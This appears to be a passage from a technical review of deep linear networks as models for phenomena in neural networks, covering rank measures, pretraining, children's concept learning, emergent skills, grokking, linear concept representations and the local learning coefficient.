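Linear and ReLU networks also separate classes in a similar way from one layer to the next. Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*, trained both kinds with 6, 8 or 10 layers on five classes of ten examples each. The 50 inputs were perpendicular vectors of length 1 in 50 dimensions, and the starting weights were random orthogonal matrices multiplied by 0.5. After training, the researchers divided the features' within-class variance by their between-class variance at every layer. In both kinds of network, each layer multiplied this ratio by a roughly constant factor, which hardly changed with the total depth.

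In a linear network, differences between examples of the same class lie in directions that the task doesn't use, where each layer keeps its starting scale ε. Differences between classes lie in the learned directions, where each layer's singular value is about m^(1/2L) for m examples per class and L layers. Each layer therefore multiplies the ratio of within-class to between-class variation by about ε²/m^(1/L), which is 0.17 for the 6-layer network and 0.20 for the 10-layer one. Yaras and colleagues proved an upper bound on this factor for linear networks, but at a starting scale of 0.5 with five classes the bound is above 1, so it doesn't guarantee the decrease seen in the experiment.

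The proof does not cover ReLU networks, so the similar pattern in them could have another cause. Changing the starting scale would be a useful test. If the linear explanation holds, halving ε should make each layer compress about four times as strongly.

Wang and colleagues made a more realistic comparison by training two networks on CIFAR-10, one with eight ReLU layers and one whose last five layers were linear. In both, the rank of the features rose over the first few layers and then fell. A linear classifier trained on the features from the end of those first layers was almost perfect on the training data. The later layers then compressed the features within each class, whether or not those layers were linear. This suggests that a deep linear network can model the later layers of a classifier, after the earlier ones have made the classes linearly separable.

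### How the three ranks can disagree

Even in a linear network, the three measurements do not agree. Suppose that a network with balanced weights has learned three modes with singular values 4, 2 and 1 from white inputs, and that its other singular values are zero. Each weight matrix has singular values s^(1/L), the last hidden layer's features have s^((L−1)/L), and squaring these gives the singular values of the Gram matrix. The effective ranks, with the exponential, are:

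| | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight matrix | 2.89 | 2.95 | 3.00 |
| Last hidden layer's features | 2.89 | 2.80 | 2.67 |
| Gram matrix of those features | 2.60 | 2.37 | 2.07 |
| Whole map | 2.60 | 2.60 | 2.60 |

All three networks compute the same function, but the rank of a weight matrix rises with depth while the rank of the Gram matrix falls. A lower Gram rank in a deeper network therefore doesn't by itself show that the network has learned a simpler function. This effect could explain part of the trend that Huh and colleagues found, but not all of it, because the rank of the whole map also fell with depth in their linear networks.

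With ReLU, the rank of the weights can also differ from the rank of the features. In the rank-1 solution of Timor and colleagues, the first weight matrix has rank 1, but each hidden unit is active on a different input, so the features have rank 2. The weights can also have higher rank than the features. If training leaves random starting weights in directions that the data don't use, the weight matrix has full rank even if the features occupy only a few directions. Weight decay removes these leftover weights, so it can lower the rank of the weight matrix without changing the function on the training data.

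The measured rank also depends on the definition. A matrix with singular values 4, 2 and 1 has an effective rank of 2.60 and a stable rank of 1.31. Its numerical rank is 3 under the definition Wang and colleagues use, which is the number of singular values needed to reach 95 per cent of their sum. Huh and colleagues found that stable rank was often close to 1 in neural networks because the largest singular value dominates, and that the number of singular values above a threshold depends heavily on the threshold.

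When comparing a linear and a nonlinear network, it is best to record all three ranks at the start and end of training, using the same definition of rank and the same held-out inputs throughout. The training losses should match, because otherwise the network that has learned less may appear biased toward low rank. The ranks of the features and the Gram matrix should also be measured after subtracting the average feature vector, as for random ReLU networks. For the weights, a more practical test is to keep only the largest few singular values of a matrix and see how much the loss rises. If the loss hardly changes, the network does not need the remaining directions on those inputs, whatever the measured rank.

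## Applying the linear model to an observed phenomenon

Researchers have used deep linear networks to explain things they observed in nonlinear networks, in children and in brains. A similar learning curve alone is weak evidence, so a good test has five steps:

1. State the phenomenon as something you can measure in both networks, such as the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss.
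2. Build the smallest linear model that shows it. Try a single layer first, because if one layer is enough, depth is not the cause. You can replace the inputs with fixed nonlinear functions of them without changing the form of the training equations, but you are then supplying features that a real network would have to learn.
3. Derive a prediction that you did not build in, such as how a learning time changes with depth or with the size of the starting weights.
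4. Fit as few constants as possible, using runs that you then leave out of the test.
5. Test the prediction on a nonlinear network, and include a change that should make the phenomenon disappear.

### Unsupervised pretraining

In the mid-2000s, researchers found that greedy layer-by-layer pretraining made deep networks train faster. Saxe and colleagues used the linear model in 2013 to work out when such pretraining helps.

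During pretraining the target is the input itself, so C equals the input correlation matrix Q, and the modes are the principal axes of the inputs. If P is the matrix of these axes, a first layer that starts from small random weights ends near R√M Pᵀ, where R is orthogonal and M is diagonal and close to the identity. A decoupled start on the real task requires a first layer of the form RAVᵀ, where A is diagonal and V is the matrix of the task's input directions. If P matches V, then D = VᵀQV is diagonal and pretraining gives a decoupled start.

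It also allows the modes to start with a larger strength u_0. For a mode with s = 4 in a two-layer network with white inputs, raising u_0 from 0.001 to 1 cuts the half-learning time from 1.04 to 0.14.

On MNIST, where D is roughly diagonal, Saxe and colleagues trained five-layer linear networks with 200 units per hidden layer. A pretrained network learned faster than one started from small random weights, even counting pretraining time. The researchers fitted no constants, but the test network was linear. Small random weights are also a weak baseline, since random orthogonal weights train as fast as pretrained ones on MNIST. Saxe and colleagues expected the analysis to describe nonlinear networks only early in training, if at all.

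This explanation is now mainly of historical interest. Saxe and colleagues already acknowledged that networks could reach state-of-the-art results without pretraining, thanks to better-scaled starting weights, better optimisers and convolutional designs. In the papers they reviewed, pretraining still sped up convergence, but well-scaled random weights and second-order optimisers could reach the same final training loss. A linear network behaves similarly, because the start affects the speed and not the minimum it reaches. They did not analyse why pretraining sometimes also improved test error. (The pretraining of today's language models is a different procedure.)

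### How children learn concepts

Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before finer ones, and long periods of little change can end in an abrupt reorganisation. Saxe and colleagues (2018) derived this broad-to-fine order for data generated by a branching tree, by calculating that broader distinctions have larger singular values.

The model also accounts for some false beliefs, such as a child's claim that worms have bones. Take the canary, salmon, oak and rose, and suppose that all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). If every item has its own input unit, scaled to make the inputs white, the modes have these singular values:

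- 1.32 for what all four items share
- 0.87 for animals versus plants
- 0.5 for canary versus salmon, and 0.5 for oak versus rose

Once learned, the first three of these modes contribute 0.25, 0.25 and −0.5 to the output "can fly" for the salmon, which add up to zero. With τ = 1 and u_0 = 0.001, this output rises to 0.36 at about t = 4.7, when the network has mostly learned that the salmon is an animal but not how it differs from the canary. The output then falls back to zero. In a one-layer network whose weights start at zero, the three contributions grow in proportion to one another and always cancel, so the temporary rise depends on the second layer.

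Saxe and colleagues also predicted which categories a network can learn from noisy data. Suppose K_o of N_o items belong to a category with K_f of N_f features. Each of these features occurs with probability p in the category's items, and the background probability is q. The network can learn the category only if its coherence,

(p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) · K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f),

is above 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of 1.26, while one of 35 items and 35 features falls just short at 0.97. Simulations of linear networks with different parameters all followed the predicted curve.

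The model fits less easily with the finding that people name things fastest at an intermediate level, such as "bird" rather than "animal" or "robin", because the plain tree always gives the broadest categories the advantage. Saxe and colleagues produced an intermediate advantage by changing the data so that categories at that level were very different from one another. They also note that naming studies involve older children and adults, so the results need not contradict the order in which infants learn.

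The evidence for this account is qualitative. Saxe and colleagues did not fit the learning times to children's ages, and their only comparison with a nonlinear network was a figure showing how representations separated in an earlier simulation trained on different data. The theory also assumes small starting weights and nearly uncorrelated inputs, so it largely ignores similarities between inputs, such as a canary looking more like a sparrow than an oak. It shows that gradual error correction can produce stages and temporary false beliefs, but not that children learn this way.

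### Sudden gains in ability

Large language models sometimes gain an ability abruptly as training time, data or model size increases. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues studied this in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), using a task with five skills. Each input has 32 random bits and a label for the skill that applies. The answer depends on whether three particular bits, different for each skill, contain an even or odd number of ones. Skill k appears with a frequency p_k proportional to k^(−1.6), so the first skill accounts for 59 per cent of the data and the fifth for 4.5 per cent.

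As in the XOR task, C is zero, so an ordinary deep linear network cannot learn any of this. Nam and colleagues therefore built the skills into the model by hand:

f = a_1 b_1 g_1 + ... + a_5 b_5 g_5

Here g_k is the correct answer, 1 or −1, if skill k applies, and zero otherwise. If a_k and b_k start equal, the strength u_k = a_k b_k follows τ du_k/dt = 2p_k u_k(S − u_k), where S is the size of the target. The time to learn a skill is therefore proportional to 1/p_k, and the fifth skill should take 13 times as long to appear as the first.

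A real network has to discover the skills, which takes extra time, data and units. Nam and colleagues represented each of these costs by one constant, fitted on a network trained on a single skill:

| Resource | Fitted constant | Prediction for five skills |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Learning is 22 times slower | Skill k appears after a time proportional to k^1.6 |
| Data | 800 examples of a skill | About 1,350 examples in total for the first skill, 17,700 for the fifth |
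| Width | 4 hidden units per skill | 20 hidden units for all five |

With these constants, the model predicted, though imperfectly, when the five skills would appear in a two-layer ReLU network. The network took longer than predicted to finish learning each skill, apparently because several units learn the same skill at different speeds. As the amount of data increased, it learned skills more abruptly than predicted. Narrow networks sometimes learned a rare skill instead of a common one.

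Nam and colleagues also trained a transformer on a version with frequencies proportional to k^(−1.9), and the times when skills appeared followed k^1.9. This supports the two-layer explanation less than it seems to, because a one-layer model with the same built-in skills learns skill k at the rate p_k and so predicts the same ratios. The shape of the curves distinguishes the two models better. When the first of the original five skills is half learned, the second has reached 20 per cent in the one-layer model but only 1 per cent in the two-layer model (if each skill starts at a thousandth of its final strength).

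The built-in skills never overlap, so the model cannot describe one skill helping or hindering another. Nam and colleagues suggest that their model works because the network learns skills at such different times that they hardly interact. This explanation is plausible for their task, but language abilities may depend on one another more.

### Grokking

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes that grokking, or delayed generalisation, occurs when a network first fits the data using its starting features (lazy training) and only later learns better ones.

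A linear network with four weights can show such a delay. Let f(x) = a_1b_1x_1 + a_2b_2x_2, and suppose the true function is x_1 but the only training example is the input (2, 1) with target 2. Many pairs of strengths a_1b_1 and a_2b_2 fit this example. If both a's start at 10 and both b's at 0, gradient flow with τ = 1 fits it by about t = 0.01, with strengths of 0.8 and 0.4. The true strengths are 1 and 0, so the network makes poor predictions on new inputs.

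A weight decay of β = 0.001 then slowly removes the imbalance between the layers. For balanced layers, the penalty increases with the sum of the strengths' absolute values, so it favours strengths of 1 and 0 over 0.8 and 0.4. The wrong strength halves by about t = 3,100 and then approaches zero, while the training example stays fitted almost exactly. If all four weights start at 0.01, the strengths are about 0.995 and 0.01 when the network first fits the example, so there is no delay.

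The lazy start is the cause of the delay in this example. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena*, show what makes a start lazy in a model with n pairs of weights, f(x) = (x/Z)(a_1b_1 + ... + a_nb_n). Suppose the weights start at σ or −σ, half the products have the right sign, and the target is sx. Training multiplies the products with the right sign by

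(1 + √(1 + r²))/r, with r = nσ²/(Zs)

and divides the others by the same factor. With r = 10 the factor is 1.1, so the weights hardly move, and with r = 0.1 it is 20. Smaller starting weights, a larger target or a smaller output multiplier 1/Z should therefore all shorten the delay.

Kumar and colleagues varied the output multiplier, adjusting the learning rate to keep early training comparable. Reducing the multiplier made grokking disappear in a network trained on MNIST, in a tanh network that learned from a teacher, and in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around like hours on a clock). Increasing it lengthened the delay. Because the size of the starting weights stayed the same, these results support their view that large weights cause grokking by making training lazy.

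The paper's own solvable example uses a network whose units have a quadratic term as well as a linear one, so it is not a deep linear network. The target is also quadratic. The network first fits the examples partly with a linear function, which raises the test loss, and its weights later turn towards the direction that the target depends on. With D inputs, lazy training needs about D² examples to learn this target, while rich training needs far fewer, so grokking occurs only with an intermediate amount of data.

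The linear account leaves several things unexplained:

- In the four-weight example, gradient flow without weight decay stops at the bad solution. Kumar and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay, in networks whose weights grew during training. These networks had fitted the data only imperfectly when the training loss first fell, so the loss could still drive further learning. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) treats weight decay as something that can trigger or speed up the transition, and cites earlier work in which the transition came later and was less sharp without it.
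- A linear network on standard inputs cannot learn modular addition, so it cannot show which features a transformer eventually finds.
- In nonlinear networks it matters which layer starts with the larger weights, even when the input and output dimensions are equal. Nam and colleagues cite work by Kunin and others in which larger weights in the later layers shortened the delay in a transformer.
- Kumar and colleagues do not predict how much data or time the transition takes, and they consider the role of adaptive optimisers poorly understood.

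The cause of grokking is still in dispute. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link between weight size and delayed generalisation as unclear. The rescaling experiments show that you can control the delay without changing the starting weights, but they don't show that every case of grokking begins with lazy training.

### Linear representations of concepts

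Many networks seem to represent a concept as a direction. In a language model, the difference between the representations of "king" and "queen" may be nearly parallel to that between "man" and "woman". People use such directions to detect concepts in a model or steer its behaviour. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) derives how these differences align during training.

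They consider two concepts with two values each, such as shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). Changing the shape from circle to square changes the average representation by 2(p + q) for red objects and 2(p − q) for blue ones, where p is the effect of shape alone and q is its interaction with colour. If p and q are perpendicular, the cosine between the two changes is

(1 − ν)/(1 + ν), with ν = |q|²/|p|²

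A cosine of 1 means that a shape direction learned from red objects applies perfectly to blue ones.

To solve the training exactly, they assume that the output weights are always at their best values for the current hidden features, with a penalty on their size. They also assume a symmetry in the inputs, the targets and the starting representation that keeps the effects of shape, colour and their interaction perpendicular. If ν_x and ν_y are the values of ν for the inputs and the targets, the last hidden layer of a balanced network with L weight matrices ends with

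ν = ν_x^(1/L) ν_y^(1 − 1/L)

Suppose the inputs have a cosine of 0 (ν_x = 1) and the targets have a cosine of 0.92 (ν_y = 0.04). The final cosine is then 0.67 with two weight matrices, 0.79 with three and 0.90 with ten. Depth improves alignment here because the targets are better aligned than the inputs.

The cosine can temporarily exceed its final value. If ν_xν_y is below 1, the shape effect grows first and the interaction catches up later. With very small starting weights, the cosine therefore comes close to 1 before it falls, and the time it spends there grows with the logarithm of one over the starting scale. If training stops before the cosine falls, the network can look permanently well aligned.

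Yang and colleagues extended the theory to infinitely wide two-layer networks with erf or leaky ReLU activations (including ordinary ReLU). They proved that, for both activations, the cosine at a unit's output is no larger in absolute value than the cosine at its input. The final alignment in erf networks is close to the linear prediction if the units stay in their nearly linear range and the penalty is weak. In ReLU networks, the final alignment depends more on the inputs. With perfectly aligned targets, a linear network always reaches a cosine of 1. In the ReLU case they solved, the cosine at the units' inputs reaches 1 only if ν_x is at most 1, and it approaches −1 as ν_x becomes very large.

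The experiments test the direction of these effects and not their exact size. In small convolutional networks with residual connections, trained on images of coloured shapes, the highest cosine fell as the starting weights grew, and the final cosine rose with depth and from layer to layer. Yang and colleagues then removed a nonlinearity, the GELU activation in the block just before the measured layer, from trained transformers:

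- In the image model DINOv3, shape alignment improved or stayed the same at every layer.
- In the language model Gemma 4 E2B, alignment improved for all 18 bilingual concepts tested, such as the direction from English to Spanish words. Classifiers trained to detect these concepts generalised as well or better for 17 of them, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

These results agree with the theorem, but the proof doesn't cover GELU, and removing GELU also changes what the block computes. In recordings from macaques, concept directions were better aligned in a later visual area than in an earlier one. The linear theory predicts this if the brain's targets are better aligned than its inputs, but many other theories of vision would also predict it. Yang and colleagues say the main limits of their work are its simplifying assumptions and the difficulty of analysing deep nonlinear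 networks.

### Calibrating a measuring tool

Researchers can also use deep linear networks to test a measuring tool, because some of the networks' properties have known values. One is the local learning coefficient λ, which measures how degenerate a minimum is, meaning how freely the weights can change without raising the loss. For a small tolerance ε, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum scales as ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. A lower λ means a more degenerate minimum.

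At an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, λ is half the number of weights, but it can be much smaller in a linear network. For example, a network of two 2-by-2 matrices has eight weights, but its output depends only on the four entries of their product. Near a perfect fit to a rank-2 matrix, λ is therefore 2 instead of 4.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate λ by disturbing the trained weights at random and measuring how much the loss rises:

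estimate = (m/ln m)(average loss nearby − loss at the minimum)

Here m is the number of training examples. The method samples nearby weights by taking small gradient steps with added noise, and a penalty keeps them close to the minimum. Computing λ exactly is intractable for most networks, but a formula exists for deep linear ones. Lau and colleagues found their estimates were accurate in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports the same test, and also finds that in small ReLU networks, estimates from small batches nearly match those from full gradients.

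*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) later made the test harder by including minima of different degeneracy within the same linear network. It compared five sampling methods on models of up to about 100 million parameters. The most accurate was a version of the noisy gradient method that adapts the step size for each weight, as RMSprop does. Such tests are needed because the usual convergence guarantees don't apply. The loss of a linear network with L weight matrices is a polynomial of degree 2L in the weights, so with two or more matrices its gradient can grow faster than those guarantees allow.

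Such a tool must be accurate on linear networks, but that doesn't guarantee accuracy elsewhere. Lau and colleagues also estimated the learning coefficient of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower estimates and better test accuracy, but there was no exact value to compare the estimates with. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) shows that the learning coefficients of deep ReLU networks are equivalent to those of linear ones, by dividing the input space into regions. Its values could serve as a benchmark for ReLU networks, but not for transformers or networks with other activation functions.
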